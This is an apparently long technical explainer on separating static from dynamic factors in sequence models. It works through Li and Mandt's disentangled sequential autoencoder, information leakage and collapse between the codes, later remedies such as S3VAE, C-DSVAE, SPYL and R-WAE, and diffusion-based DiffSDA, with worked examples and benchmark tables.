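
The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. So

log p(x) ≥ E_q[ log p(x, s, d) − log q(s, d | x) ]

The right-hand side is the ELBO. Now insert the model for p and the full encoder for q. Each is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

ELBO = E_q[ Σ_t log p(x_t | s, d_t) + log p(s) − log q(s | x) + Σ_t ( log p(d_t | d_1..d_{t−1}) − log q(d_t | s, x) ) ]

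The average of log q − log p, with codes drawn from q, is a KL divergence. Pairing each prior with its encoder term gives the objective in its usual form:

ELBO = E_q[ Σ_t log p(x_t | s, d_t) ] − KL( q(s | x) ‖ p(s) ) − Σ_t E_q[ KL( q(d_t | s, x) ‖ p(d_t | d_1..d_{t−1}) ) ]

With the factorised encoder, q(d_t | x_t) replaces q(d_t | s, x). The last term still contains an average because the prior for d_t depends on the earlier dynamic codes, which are random. In practice, one estimates this average by drawing a series of codes from the encoder.

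Each divergence compares two bell curves and has an exact formula. If the encoder gives a coordinate mean m and variance v, and the prior gives it mean μ and variance σ², the penalty is

½ [ ln(σ²/v) + (v + (m − μ)²)/σ² − 1 ]

This formula also shows that the objective favours storing static information in s, where it is penalised once rather than in every frame. Suppose one coordinate records a character's hair colour, with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1, in a clip of eight frames. The penalty is about 3.8 if the colour is stored once in s, and about 30 if it is stored in all eight dynamic codes, each with its own standard bell curve as prior.

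A recurrent prior removes most of that difference. It can learn to predict each value from the average of the earlier ones, which after n frames reduces the penalty to ½ ln(1 + 1/n). The first frame still has a penalty of 3.8, but the other seven together add only ½ ln 8, or about 1.0. The total is about 4.8, slightly more than with s because the encoder adds fresh noise in each frame. The prior that makes smooth movement possible therefore also lets the model repeat the hair colour in every dynamic code with little added penalty.

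Hernández Albarracín and Ramírez Rivera (2021), in *Video Reenactment as Inductive Bias for Content-Motion Disentanglement*, made the opposite choice. They cut a video into chunks of several frames and give each chunk's motion code an independent standard normal prior, which penalizes repeating static information across the codes. As a result, the prior doesn't model how one chunk follows another. They acknowledge that the chunks may not join smoothly and compensate by requiring the content code of any chunk to work for the other chunks of the same video.

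### Why the dynamic codes are small

Since the penalty does little to keep hair colour out of the dynamic codes, Li and Mandt rely on the small size of d_t. In their Sprites model, s has 256 numbers and each d_t has 32, which is meant to be barely enough for the pose. If d_t also stores hair colour, it encodes the pose less precisely and reconstruction gets worse. Storing hair colour in s, once for the whole sequence, frees that space.

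But 32 numbers are more than enough to describe these cartoons. Identifying one of 1,296 characters takes about 10 bits, and identifying one of 72 poses (nine actions with eight frames each) takes about 6. A coordinate with a standard normal prior and an encoder standard deviation of 0.1 can hold about 3.3 bits, so five such coordinates could in principle hold both the character and its pose. The size limit therefore encourages the split but doesn't guarantee it.

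Even a much smaller dynamic code can take in static content. On videos of rotating toys, Denton and Birodkar used 10 numbers for pose and 128 for content. When they trained without the discriminator, the pose code still took in content, which dominated the generated images. Tulyakov and colleagues divided a fixed total of 60 numbers between content and motion. They expected a larger motion code to give better control over facial expressions, but the faces became unrecognisable, so they settled on 50 for content and 10 for motion. Because the total was fixed, this may only show that faces need a large content code.

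Making d_t very small is also risky because the encoder computes s from the whole clip. The encoder could then store the entire movement in s and use the dynamic codes only to count the frames from 1 to 8. Berman and colleagues later largely prevented this by computing s from a single frame, which cannot show a whole movement. They also subtract that frame's features from those of the other frames before computing the dynamic codes.

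### One training step

The following steps process one clip. In practice they run on a batch of clips at once.

1. Pass each frame through a small network, convolutional for video, to get a feature vector.
2. Run an LSTM over the feature vectors of the whole clip to get a mean and a standard deviation for s. Draw s = mean + standard deviation × ε, where ε is noise from the standard bell curve.
3. Compute a mean and a standard deviation for every d_t. The factorised encoder uses only the features of frame t, while the full encoder uses s and the features of all frames. Draw each d_t in the same way as s.
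4. Feed d_0 = 0, d_1, ..., d_{T−1} into the LSTM of the prior to get the prior mean and variance for every d_t.
5. Decode each pair (s, d_t) into a frame and compare it with the real one.
6. Add up half the squared errors, the KL divergence for s and the T divergences for the dynamic codes. The sum is the negative ELBO, up to a constant.
7. Average over the batch, compute the gradient and update the weights of all the networks together.

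Step 7 is possible because the noise ε is separate from the mean and standard deviation, which lets the gradient pass through the random draw to the encoder. Step 7 also updates the prior, which therefore learns to predict whatever the encoder puts into the dynamic codes, including static information.

*Dynamical Variational Autoencoders* reports training this model with the Adam optimiser on batches of 128 sequences, using a learning rate of 0.002 for speech and 0.0001 for human motion, and stopping when the score on held-out data no longer improved. For human motion, the weight of the KL terms rose from 0 to 1 over the first 50 passes through the data. This gives the decoder time to start using the codes before the full penalty applies, which makes collapse less likely.

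The same experiments compared how accurately several models reconstruct encoded speech. The disentangled sequential autoencoder reached a signal-to-distortion ratio of 9.2 decibels (higher is better). A deep Kalman filter, which has dynamic codes with a shorter memory and no static code, reached 9.3. A variational autoencoder that treats each frame separately reached only 5.3. Modelling time clearly improved reconstruction, but adding a static code did not, although the mismatch between the encoder and the true posterior may have limited the disentangled model. Reconstruction accuracy alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the model with a static code.

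### Generating, resampling and swapping

After training, the same networks allow four operations:

- To generate a new sequence, draw s from its prior, draw d_1, feed it back into the recurrent prior to draw d_2, and so on. Then decode each frame.
- To give a character new movements, encode a clip, keep its s and draw new dynamic codes from the prior.
- To give a movement to new characters, keep the dynamic codes of the clip and draw a new s.
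- To swap, encode clips a and b and decode the s of a with the dynamic codes of b. With the full encoder, this also requires the s of b, because the encoder needs it to compute the dynamic codes of b.

Swapping tests the encoder and decoder, because it uses only codes from real clips. Resampling also tests the prior, which generates the new codes. If a resampled character flickers between two hairstyles, the hairstyle may have leaked into the dynamic codes, or the prior may have produced a series of codes unlike those the decoder was trained on.

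### What the model did on Sprites

Li and Mandt trained on 1,000 of the 1,296 characters and tested on the other 296. To measure how well a code controls its factors, they kept one code from a test clip and drew the other from the prior. A classifier trained on labelled frames then labelled the original and new frames. The table gives the share of frames for which the two labels differed.

| Attribute | Code kept | Code redrawn | Labels that differed |
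|---|---|---|---|
| Hairstyle | Static | Dynamic | 0.06% |
| Top | Static | Dynamic | 0.34% |
| Trousers | Static | Dynamic | 1.82% |
| Skin colour | Static | Dynamic | 3.98% |
| Action | Dynamic | Static | 8.11% |

Random labels would differ 83 percent of the time for an attribute with six variants and 89 percent of the time for the nine actions. So each code had strong control over the attributes it was supposed to hold. These numbers are for the factorised encoder, and the full encoder's were almost identical. They do not rule out leakage into the dynamic codes.

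Li and Mandt also generated 200 clips from the same s with different dynamic codes and classified every frame. Clothing and hair mostly stayed the same from the first frame to the last, though some attributes drifted. The actions varied widely, so s contained little information about them. When they instead fixed the dynamic codes and varied s, the characters varied and the actions mostly stayed the same, with occasional jumps from one action to another.

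A few generated clips showed things that never occur in the data, such as an unfamiliar hairstyle. In one case, characters turned from left to right partway through a clip. Li and Mandt present this as a sign that the model generalises to new actions. It also implies that the dynamic codes hold at least some of the information about viewing direction, although the objective did not require this. Direction counts as static in this data set, but s is the same for every frame, so a character could not have turned within a clip if s had determined its direction.

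### What the model did on speech

Each 200-millisecond piece of TIMIT speech has 20 time steps. To test the codes, Li and Mandt averaged an utterance's static codes over its pieces, and its dynamic codes over all pieces and time steps. They then tried to tell whether two utterances came from the same speaker by how similar their averages were, using 18,336 pairs from 24 speakers. The table compares the resulting equal error rates with those of the FHVAE and of i-vectors, then a standard way to represent a speaker.

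| Model | Numbers per code | Error from static code | Error from dynamic codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-vector | 200 | 9.82% | – |
| FHVAE, α = 0 | 16 | 5.06% | – |
| FHVAE, α = 10 | 32 | 2.38% | 22.47% |
| Li and Mandt, factorised encoder | 16 | 4.78% | 17.84% |
| Li and Mandt, factorised encoder | 64 | 4.94% | 17.49% |
| Li and Mandt, full encoder | 16 | 5.64% | 19.20% |
| Li and Mandt, full encoder | 64 | 4.82% | 18.89% |

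The static codes identified speakers better than i-vectors did, without any speaker labels. The dynamic codes identified speakers considerably less well than i-vectors, which Li and Mandt considered a good result. But the dynamic codes' error of 17.84 percent is still far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so they kept a great deal of information about the speaker. Averaging over time is a good way to find this information, because it cancels much of what changes during an utterance and keeps what is constant.

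The full encoder raised the error from the dynamic codes by about 1.4 points at both sizes, which is the direction the sensor example suggests. Most of the leakage remained, though, so the factorised encoder was not the main cause. Reducing the codes from 64 numbers to 16 changed the error by less than half a point. In all four versions, s and d_t were the same size, so these experiments did not test a small d_t with a large s, the arrangement that follows from Li and Mandt's argument.

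The voice conversions sounded right despite the leakage, although Li and Mandt found it harder to turn a woman's voice into a man's than the reverse. The gap between the two error rates was 13 points for their factorised encoder with 16 numbers and 20 points for the FHVAE with the extra term. In 2025, Zisling and colleagues reached a gap of 42 points on TIMIT with a diffusion decoder.

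## Preventing information from leaking between the two codes

In Li and Mandt's speech experiments, information about the speaker leaked into the dynamic codes. Dynamic information can also leak into the static code, for example when the code for a smiling woman records her smile as well as her face. Leakage often occurs with collapse, in which the decoder ignores a code entirely. If the dynamic codes already contain the whole face, the static code s adds nothing, so the decoder can ignore it.

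### Why the training objective allows both

The ELBO penalises s through the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior. *Contrastively Disentangled Sequential Variational Autoencoder* splits the average of this penalty over the data set into two parts:

E_x[KL(q(s|x) ‖ p(s))] = I(s; x) + KL(q(s) ‖ p(s))

Here x is a whole clip and q(s) is the distribution of static codes pooled over all clips. Adding and subtracting log q(s) inside the average gives the result. The first part is the mutual information between the code and the clip, so the ELBO penalises every bit of information s stores about the clip. The same holds for the dynamic codes, but no term compares the two codes.

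This explains why s collapses. Once the dynamic codes contain the face, a second copy in s adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training removes it.

Dynamic information can leak into s just as easily. Each MUG clip shows one of six expressions, and recording which one takes 2.6 bits. The objective penalizes those bits equally in s and in the first dynamic code, so it does little to keep them out of s.

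### Collapse in recordings of violins and trumpets

In *Towards Robust Unsupervised Disentanglement of Sequential Data*, Luo, Ewert and Dixon (2022) trained Li and Mandt's model on music in which one instrument plays a melody. The instrument is the static factor and the melody is the dynamic one. One data set had 3,000 short melodies played with synthesised violin or trumpet sounds, and the other had four-second excerpts from real recordings. The static code had 16 numbers, and they tried 8, 16 and 32 numbers for each dynamic code.

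In the test, a violin clip was given the static code of a trumpet clip, then decoded and encoded again. A linear classifier was used to predict the instrument from the new static code. Li and Mandt's model did worst in most configurations. Several partly improved versions worked with 8 numbers per dynamic code but came closer to collapse with 32. The sound quality of the reconstructions improved over the same range, so judging the models by ear would have favoured those that separated static from dynamic factors least well.

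The classifier could often identify the instrument before the swap but failed afterwards. Luo and colleagues conclude that the decoder tended to ignore s, even though the encoder's means for s differed between instruments. For example, suppose one coordinate of s has mean 0.1 for violins and −0.1 for trumpets, with standard deviation 1 for both. The penalty is only ½ × 0.1² = 0.005. A classifier given the means separates the instruments perfectly, but the decoder receives random draws, which overlap so much that they carry less than 0.01 bits about the instrument. A probe on the encoder's means therefore can't rule out collapse, but a probe on the draws or a swap test can detect it.

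Luo and colleagues blame the prior for s, a standard bell curve, because a single bell curve fits two clusters of instruments badly. They also point to the large capacity of the dynamic codes. Each clip has 251 time steps, so even with 8 numbers per step the dynamic codes hold 2,008 numbers, compared with 16 in s.

### What a small dynamic code costs

Li and Mandt's remedy was to keep d_t small, and most later models do the same. On MUG, C-DSVAE (the model from *Contrastively Disentangled Sequential Variational Autoencoder*) uses 128 numbers for s and 8 for each d_t. Zhu and colleagues list the reverse for their model, S3VAE, with 8 static and 128 dynamic. C-DSVAE otherwise copies S3VAE's video architecture, so Zhu and colleagues may have printed the two numbers in the wrong order. The order matters for reproducing the results because it determines whether S3VAE's extra losses work alone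 or together with a small d_t.

A dynamic code of eight numbers may be enough for a posed facial expression, but it leaves little room to describe the movements of a pianist's hands or a street full of people. In the music experiments, the pitch of the reconstructed melodies became more accurate as the dynamic codes grew. A code small enough to exclude information about the instrument can therefore also lose part of the melody.

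A related approach restricts each dynamic code to a vector from a fixed list. *Combining audio control and style transfer using latent diffusion* (2024) describes an audio model that does this and reports that the restriction degrades reconstruction.

Limiting the size of the dynamic code requires no labels, so the method can still be called unsupervised. But the researcher has to know roughly how complex the motion is to set the limit. In practice, researchers try several sizes, and if they keep the one that scores best with a judge that relies on labels, they have used labels to choose the size.

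### Training the static code first

Luo and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. For the first 300 passes through the data, they freeze the encoder and the prior of the dynamic codes at their random starting values. During this stage, the dynamic codes are random projections of the frames. Training cannot adapt them to hold the most useful information, so the decoder has to get as much as it can from s.

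The second stage trains the whole model, but with a different prior for s. Each clip's prior is the distribution over s that the encoder assigned to that clip at the end of the first stage. The penalty is now zero if this distribution stays the same, whereas the usual penalty is zero if s collapses.

They also add four losses based on swapping. For example, they replace the s of a violin melody with a trumpet's, decode it and encode the result. Two losses require the new static code to match the trumpet's and the new dynamic codes to match those of the original melody. The other two do the same for a swap of the dynamic codes. A model with a collapsed s satisfies all four, because replacing s then changes nothing, so the first stage is essential. Without the losses, the model moved towards collapse as the dynamic codes grew. With both the first stage and the losses, it passed the instrument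 test at all three sizes, and its sound quality improved with size.

This method is fully unsupervised because it uses no labels, outside tools or altered copies of the data. However, every training clip has its own prior, so there is no obvious distribution from which to draw a new s, and Luo and colleagues leave generation from the prior to future work. They also say that balancing disentanglement against reconstruction remains difficult. *Combining audio control and style transfer using latent diffusion* goes further, listing their strategy among those that degrade reconstruction.

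### Shuffled frames and outside tools

S3VAE adds three losses to the ELBO. The first compares the static code s of a clip with the code s⁺ of the same clip after shuffling its frames, and with the code s⁻ of another clip chosen at random:

L = max(‖s − s⁺‖ − ‖s − s⁻‖ + 1, 0)

If the shuffled copy is at distance 0.4 and the other clip at distance 1.1, the loss is 0.3. It reaches zero once the other clip's distance exceeds the shuffled copy's by at least 1. Without the other clip, the model could reduce the loss to zero by giving every clip the same code.

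Shuffling changes only the order of the frames. A shuffled clip of a smile still contains the smiling frames, so s can record the smile and only has to discard whether it grows or fades. Under the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, a code is sure to exclude a variable only if that variable might change between the two copies, and shuffling never removes the smile. Choosing the other clip at random causes a smaller problem. With 52 people in MUG, about one choice in fifty shows the same person, and the loss then pushes apart two codes that should be equal.

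The second loss makes the dynamic codes d_t predict something known to change. For general video, Zhu and colleagues run FlowNet2, an existing network that estimates how each part of the picture moves, and d_t has to predict which patches move most. For faces, d_t has to predict how far the eyes and mouth are open, as measured by a landmark detector. For speech, d_t has to predict whether a segment is silent, as determined by a volume threshold.

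The third loss penalises the mutual information between s and each d_t, which Zhu and colleagues estimate by calculating how probable each clip's code is under the encoder distributions of all the clips in a batch. Because the penalty applies to each step separately, a small amount of shared information in each step can add up to a lot over a clip, as in the earlier example of gait and body shape. The penalty also fails when the codes of different clips hardly overlap. Each code is then probable only under its own clip's distribution, and the estimate settles at log(NM), for N training clips and batches of M, whatever the codes contain. This constant has no gradient, so the penalty stops having any effect.

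Zhu and colleagues removed the losses one at a time on the MUG dataset. To test each version of the model, they kept the dynamic codes of a real clip, sampled a new static code s, and used a judge to check whether the expression had stayed the same.

| Version of S3VAE | Expression preserved |
|---|---|
| None of the three losses | 53.83% |
| Without the shuffling loss | 61.45% |
| Without the facial measurements | 58.32% |
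| Without the information penalty | 66.07% |
| All three losses | 70.51% |
| Human labels instead of the three losses | 72.32% |

The full model comes close to the version with human labels. The facial measurements contribute most, as expected, since the openings of the eyes and mouth already describe much of an expression. The percentages measure only whether the dynamic codes control the expression. The evidence on whether the face leaks into the dynamic codes comes from pictures that combine a woman's static code with a man's dynamic codes. Without the information penalty, traces of the man's beard appeared on the woman, and without the shuffling loss the beard was more obvious.

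Zhu and colleagues call their method self-supervised, which is accurate for shuffling and volume because both come from the recording itself. Landmark detectors, however, usually learn from faces that people have annotated, so using them brings in human labels indirectly. The method also needs a new auxiliary task for each kind of data. The weights of the three losses are 1,000, 100 and 1 on every data set.

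### Comparing the pooled codes with the prior

Han, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled Recurrent Wasserstein Autoencoder*, change the penalty itself. The ELBO penalises each clip whose codes differ from the prior. Their model, R-WAE, compares only the pooled codes of all clips with the prior. It minimises

Σ_t ‖x_t − x̂_t‖² + β₁ D(q(s), p(s)) + β₂ Σ_t D(q(d_t | d_1..d_{t−1}), p(d_t | d_1..d_{t−1}))

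where x̂_t is the reconstructed frame and D measures the difference between two distributions. The name comes from the Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another. Han and colleagues prove that their loss is an upper bound on a penalised form of this distance between real and generated sequences.

Suppose the encoder gives one coordinate of s a standard deviation of 0.1 for each clip, and the means for different clips follow a bell curve with variance 0.99. Pooled over all clips, the codes have variance 0.99 + 0.01 = 1 and match the prior exactly, so R-WAE applies no penalty. The ELBO applies an average penalty of ½ ln 100, or about 2.3 nats, which equals the 3.3 bits that the coordinate stores about each clip. Because R-WAE doesn't penalise those bits, it removes the pressure towards collapse.

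It also removes the pressure on the dynamic codes, so the model can store the face a second time in every d_t without increasing the loss. No term in the loss penalises overlap between s and the dynamic codes, so most of the protection against leakage must come from the small size of d_t, which has fewer than 20 numbers in the video experiments. *Contrastively Disentangled Sequential Variational Autoencoder* shows a swap in which R-WAE's dynamic codes transferred the shape of a 9 along with its movement. This is a single example from a competing paper, but one would expect this kind of failure from the loss.

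The pooled distribution has no simple formula, so training has to compare samples. Han and colleagues use either a discriminator or the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar points are within each set of samples with how similar they are across the two sets. Luo and colleagues consider both hard to tune. The basic model is unsupervised. In an extended version, Han and colleagues also supply the number of different actions in the data, which they rightly call weak supervision.

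### Rewarding information and penalising overlap

C-DSVAE cancels the penalty on information in a similar way and adds a penalty on overlap. Its objective, to be maximised, is

E[log p(x|s, d)] − KL_s − KL_d + I(s; x) + I(d; x) − I(s; d)

where d stands for all the dynamic codes of a clip, and KL_s and KL_d are the two penalties from the ELBO. The last five terms together equal −KL(q(s, d) ‖ p(s) p(d)), the negative divergence between the pooled codes and the prior. Because I(s; d) covers the whole series of dynamic codes, it includes information that builds up over time, which the step-by-step penalty of S3VAE misses.

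This objective is not a lower bound on the log-likelihood, as the ELBO is, although the paper presents it as one. A data set of two equally frequent clips gives a counterexample. Suppose the static code is 0 for one clip and 1 for the other, each value has prior probability ½, and the decoder reproduces the right clip with certainty. Each clip then has log-probability ln ½ ≈ −0.69. But the objective is 0, which is higher, because the reconstruction term is 0 and the pooled codes match the prior. The proof fails because it replaces an average over the pooled codes with an average over the codes of a single clip. The objective can still train a good model, but its value is not a reliable measure of how well the model fits the data.

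The paper estimates the two rewarded terms with a contrastive formula. For the dynamic codes it is

C(d) = E[log( φ(d, d⁺) / (φ(d, d⁺) + Σ_j φ(d, d^j)) )] + log(n + 1)

φ(a, b) = exp(cos(a, b) / 0.5)

Here d⁺ comes from an altered copy of the clip that keeps the same movement, the d^j come from n other clips in the batch, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two codes. Suppose the cosine is 0.9 for the altered copy and 0.1 for each of three other clips. The fraction is 6.05/(6.05 + 3 × 1.22) = 0.62, and the estimate is ln 0.62 + ln 4 = 0.91, or 1.3 bits. If all four cosines were equal, the fraction would be ¼ and the estimate would be zero.

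The altered copies come from two augmentations:

- For s, C-DSVAE shuffles or reverses the frames. The appearance stays the same and the order changes.
- For d, it crops, reshapes and blurs the frames and distorts their colours. For speech it applies a classical voice conversion algorithm. The movement or the words should stay the same while the appearance or the voice changes.

The model computes C for both the original and the altered clip and takes the average.

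The formula is a poor measure of information. The largest batch in the paper's test of batch sizes had 256 clips. At that size, the estimate would reach only about 2.9 bits, even if every altered copy received the same code as its original and the codes of different clips pointed as far apart as possible. Identifying one of the 630 speakers in TIMIT takes 9.3 bits. The formula works better as a training signal that makes the codes ignore whatever the augmentations change.

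The ablations support this reading. On MUG, the plain model of Li and Mandt preserved the expression in 54.29 percent of clips. The share was 66.25 percent with all the information terms estimated as in S3VAE, and 81.16 percent with the contrastive formula and its augmentations. More than half of the improvement therefore came with the augmentations. The mutual information between s and d also fell during training when the objective did not penalize it.

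On moving digits, the test kept s, drew new dynamic codes and measured how often the judge still recognised the same digits. The rate was 88.19 percent with neither augmentation and 97.84 percent with both. The first figure is for the plain model, which also lacks the contrastive terms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the augmentations. With only one augmentation, the results were 92.02 and 95.25 percent, but the paper's table and text are inconsistent about which result belongs to which augmentation. On speech, shuffling had the larger effect, according to the table.

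Each augmentation leaves in some of the information it is meant to remove. Shuffling leaves the smile in the clip, as it does in S3VAE. Distorting colours changes skin and hair but leaves most of the shape of the face, so the dynamic codes can encode that shape and still match between the two copies. An augmentation can also destroy information it should preserve. Colour distortion, for example, would be a bad choice for a video of a traffic light changing from red to green.

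The objective uses no labels, but the augmentations rely on a person's knowledge of what counts as appearance and what counts as movement. Labels probably also influenced the choice of model. The paper tried four weights for the KL terms and seven for the contrastive terms, then kept the version with the best validation accuracy, and the accuracy it reports comes from a classifier trained on labels. Since Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to select good models without labels, using them for selection could have helped substantially.

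### Taking examples from the model itself

Naiman, Berman and Azencot (2023), in *Sample and Predict Your Latent*, keep the objective of C-DSVAE but replace the augmentations. They argue that augmentations depend too much on the type of data. Rotating an image makes sense, but rotating a sound doesn't, and shuffling a patient's vital signs could produce a misleading record. Their method, SPYL, finds examples for the static code as follows:

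1. Encode a batch of clips, which gives a distribution over static codes for each one.
2. For a given clip, find the nearest and the farthest of the other distributions in the batch.
3. Draw static codes from the nearest ones as positive examples and from the farthest ones as negative examples.
4. Combine each of these with dynamic codes drawn from the prior, and decode them into new clips.
5. Encode the new clips, and use the resulting static codes in the contrastive formula.

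Steps 4 and 5 are there because a batch contains a limited variety of clips. They may also directly reduce leakage, for much the same reason as the swapping losses of Luo and colleagues. If the dynamic codes determined the face, a clip generated with new dynamic codes would show a new face, and the encoder would return a static code different from the one used to generate the clip. The contrastive loss therefore favours a decoder that takes the face from the static code s.

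Choosing examples by distance is more fragile. If each of the 52 people in MUG is equally likely to appear, a batch of 128 clips has a 92 percent chance of containing another clip of the same person. With the 1,000 training characters in Sprites, the chance of another clip of the same character is only 12 percent, so the nearest clip usually shows a different character with a few of the same attributes, and the loss pulls the two together anyway. The method also depends on the codes it is meant to improve. If s already stores the smile, its nearest neighbours may well be other smiling people, and treating them as positive examples reinforces the leak.

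SPYL is closer to unsupervised than S3VAE or C-DSVAE, because its examples need no outside tool and no decision about which changes are harmless. But the examples become useful only after the model has at least roughly separated the factors. SPYL also keeps all six of C-DSVAE's loss terms and requires extra decoding and encoding at every training step.

### Subtracting one frame from the others

Berman and colleagues changed the architecture instead of the loss. Their single-frame model works in five steps:

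1. A network turns each frame x_t into a feature vector g_t.
2. Further layers compute the mean and variance of s from the features of one frame, for example g_1.
3. The model subtracts those features from the features of the other frames, which gives g_t − g_1.
4. A recurrent network reads the differences in order and returns the dynamic codes.
5. The decoder combines s with each d_t to rebuild the frames, and training maximises an ordinary ELBO.

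The subtraction is easiest to understand if the features are a sum, g_t = a + b_t, where a describes the face and b_t the expression. Then a cancels, leaving g_t − g_1 = b_t − b_1, so the decoder can get information about the face only from s.

Even with s read from one frame, the dynamic codes could hold the face as easily as before if the recurrent network read the full features of every frame.

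Nothing forces the network to learn features that add up in this way. If the features were a product, such as body size times the position of the legs, the difference would still contain body size. The static code also contains some dynamic information, even in the additive case, because the decoder needs b_1 to recover b_t from the difference and can get it only from s. The static code must therefore store the expression in the chosen frame. If that frame shows a smile, combining this s with a frowning man's dynamic codes could produce an expression between a smile and a frown.

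The choice of reference frame matters for the same reason. Moving the frame during training would change the meaning of every difference. Users of this method should therefore fix the frame's position in advance and check that the frame usually shows the static factor. For example, a silent first frame would be a bad reference for a speaker's voice.

The method is unsupervised, since it uses no labels, outside tools or augmentations. It assumes that one frame reveals all the static information and that subtraction is a sensible way to remove that information.

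### The remedies side by side

The number of loss terms matters because each one usually needs a weight, and the best weights are hard to identify without labels. In 2025, Zisling and colleagues went further than Berman and colleagues by training their diffusion model with a single loss term. They attribute the separation of the two codes partly to all frames sharing the static code s. The counts of loss terms below include the reconstruction term and the two penalties for departing from the prior.

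| Remedy | What it assumes about the data | Loss terms | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dynamic code | Motion needs few numbers | 3 | Loses complex motion, or still leaks |
| Two-stage training with swapping losses | Static factors hold still for the whole clip | 7 | Weaker reconstruction, no common prior for new static codes |
| S3VAE | Order doesn't affect static factors, and a tool can measure the motion | 6 | s keeps whatever survives shuffling |
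| R-WAE | The pooled codes fit the chosen prior | 3 | Static information appears in both codes |
| C-DSVAE | The augmentations change only one kind of factor | 6 | Codes keep whatever the augmentations leave unchanged |
| SPYL | Clips with similar codes share the same factor | 6 | Early mistakes reinforce themselves |
| Single frame with subtraction | One fixed frame shows all static factors | 3 | s stores the state of the chosen frame |

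## Using diffusion decoders for real video

Most of the models so far were trained on small frames of cartoons, digits or posed faces. On YouTube footage, variational autoencoders also produce blurred pictures.

### Why variational autoencoders blur real footage

A decoder that minimises squared error predicts the average of all the images consistent with its codes. Suppose the codes don't determine whether the edge of a lip is just left or right of a certain pixel, so the pixel is equally likely to be 0 (skin) or 1 (lip). Predicting either 0 or 1 gives an average squared error of ½, while predicting ½ gives ¼. The best prediction is therefore a shade between skin and lip, and a face with many such pixels looks blurry. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the same explanation for oversmoothed video from small codes in *MotionStrata*.

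A small dynamic code makes the blur worse because it leaves more of each frame undetermined. In *DiViD*, Gheisari and Genovesio (2025) add that the usual ways to sharpen a variational autoencoder's output introduce a hierarchy of latent variables, which can impede disentanglement.

A diffusion model is a network trained to estimate a clean picture from a copy with random noise of varying strength added. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise, estimates the clean picture, moves a small step towards that estimate and repeats. The first estimates are blurred because they average over many possible pictures. Each step moves the picture slightly towards one possibility, such as lip rather than skin at a given spot, and later estimates build on that, so the final picture is sharp. If the network also receives codes that describe the picture, they guide it towards a particular face with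 a particular expression. The network fills in whatever the codes leave open with plausible detail, so a sharp frame doesn't prove that the codes contain that detail.

### DiffSDA step by step

Zisling and colleagues built DiffSDA, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, on this principle. For a ten-frame clip from VoxCeleb, training works as follows:

1. A pretrained autoencoder compresses each frame of 256 × 256 pixels from 196,608 numbers to 4,096. The remaining steps use these compressed frames, written x_t below.
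2. A convolutional network extracts features from each frame. As with speech, two LSTMs turn these features into the codes: 512 numbers for s and 12 for each d_t, or 632 for the whole clip.
3. The model adds noise σε to each frame, where ε comes from the standard bell curve and the strength σ varies at random.
4. A denoising network D receives the noisy frame, the noise level, s and d_t, and estimates the clean frame. The codes act by rescaling the network's internal features. D processes each frame separately, so information about the rest of the clip can reach it only through the codes.
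5. The error of the estimate updates the encoder and the denoiser together.

The loss has a single term:

L = E[ w(σ) ‖D(x_t + σε, σ, s, d_t) − x_t‖² ]

The weight w(σ) balances the different noise levels. Like R-WAE's loss, the diffusion loss doesn't penalise the information in either kind of code, so only the size of the dynamic codes limits what they can store.

Once the encoder is trained, a second, smaller diffusion model, the prior, learns the joint distribution of s and all the dynamic codes. This allows the two kinds of code to depend on each other. To generate a new clip, one samples a set of codes from the prior and denoises each frame conditioned on them.

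### Two reasons why the codes might separate

Zisling and colleagues give two reasons why one loss term is enough. All frames share s, so it should not hold dynamic information, and each d_t is too small to store static features easily. They tested both reasons on VoxCeleb using four models with 128 numbers in s, two of which computed a separate s for every frame. In the table, identity is the share of swaps in which a face recognition system still accepted the person after the dynamic codes changed. The keypoint error is the distance between facial landmarks in the swapped clip and the clip that supplied the motion.

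| Numbers in d_t | s shared by all frames | Identity preserved | Keypoint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Yes | 64.36% | 2.88 |
| 128 | Yes | 18.03% | 2.08 |
| 16 | No | 56.75% | 12.64 |
| 128 | No | 48.41% | 12.28 |

Sharing s is essential. When s wasn't shared, the keypoint error rose more than fourfold because the motion moved into the static codes. On MUG, the share of swaps that kept the right expression fell from 80.08 to 16.71 percent, about what guessing among six expressions would give. But this only partly supports the first reason, because the experiment doesn't measure how much motion a shared s still contains. As in Li and Mandt's model, s comes from the whole clip, so it could describe an entire movement.

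The size of d_t also matters a great deal on VoxCeleb. With 128 numbers instead of 16, the dynamic codes encoded much of the face, and the model preserved identity in only 18 percent of swaps. The larger codes reproduced the motion more accurately, so the trade-off from the earlier models remains. On MUG, going from 64 numbers to 256 lowered identity preservation only from 95.59 to 92.12 percent. With a single loss term, the user has no loss weights to tune but still has to choose the size of d_t, and Zisling and colleagues use 12 to 64 numbers for their video data sets. Even the best of the four VoxCeleb models lost the person's identity in more than a third of swaps.

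### Swaps on real faces and bodies

The main tests use three data sets that were new to this field: VoxCeleb; CelebV-HQ, with 35,666 clips of 15,653 people; and TaiChi-HD, which shows whole bodies practising tai chi, here at only 64 × 64 pixels. Zisling and colleagues compared DiffSDA with SPYL and with the single-frame model of Berman and colleagues, using the same fixed list of random clip pairs for every model. The identity distance measures how far the swapped person is from the one who supplied s. Lower is better for both measures.

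| Data set | Measure | SPYL | Single-frame model | DiffSDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb | Identity distance | 1.058 | 1.026 | 0.846 |
| VoxCeleb | Keypoint error | 4.71 | 10.96 | 2.79 |
| CelebV-HQ | Identity distance | 0.631 | 0.751 | 0.540 |
| CelebV-HQ | Keypoint error | 39.16 | 28.69 | 6.93 |
| TaiChi-HD | Identity distance | 0.443 | 0.325 | 0.326 |
| TaiChi-HD | Keypoint error | 7.68 | 6.31 | 2.14 |

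DiffSDA is best everywhere except for identity on TaiChi-HD, where it is 0.001 behind the single-frame model, in effect a tie.

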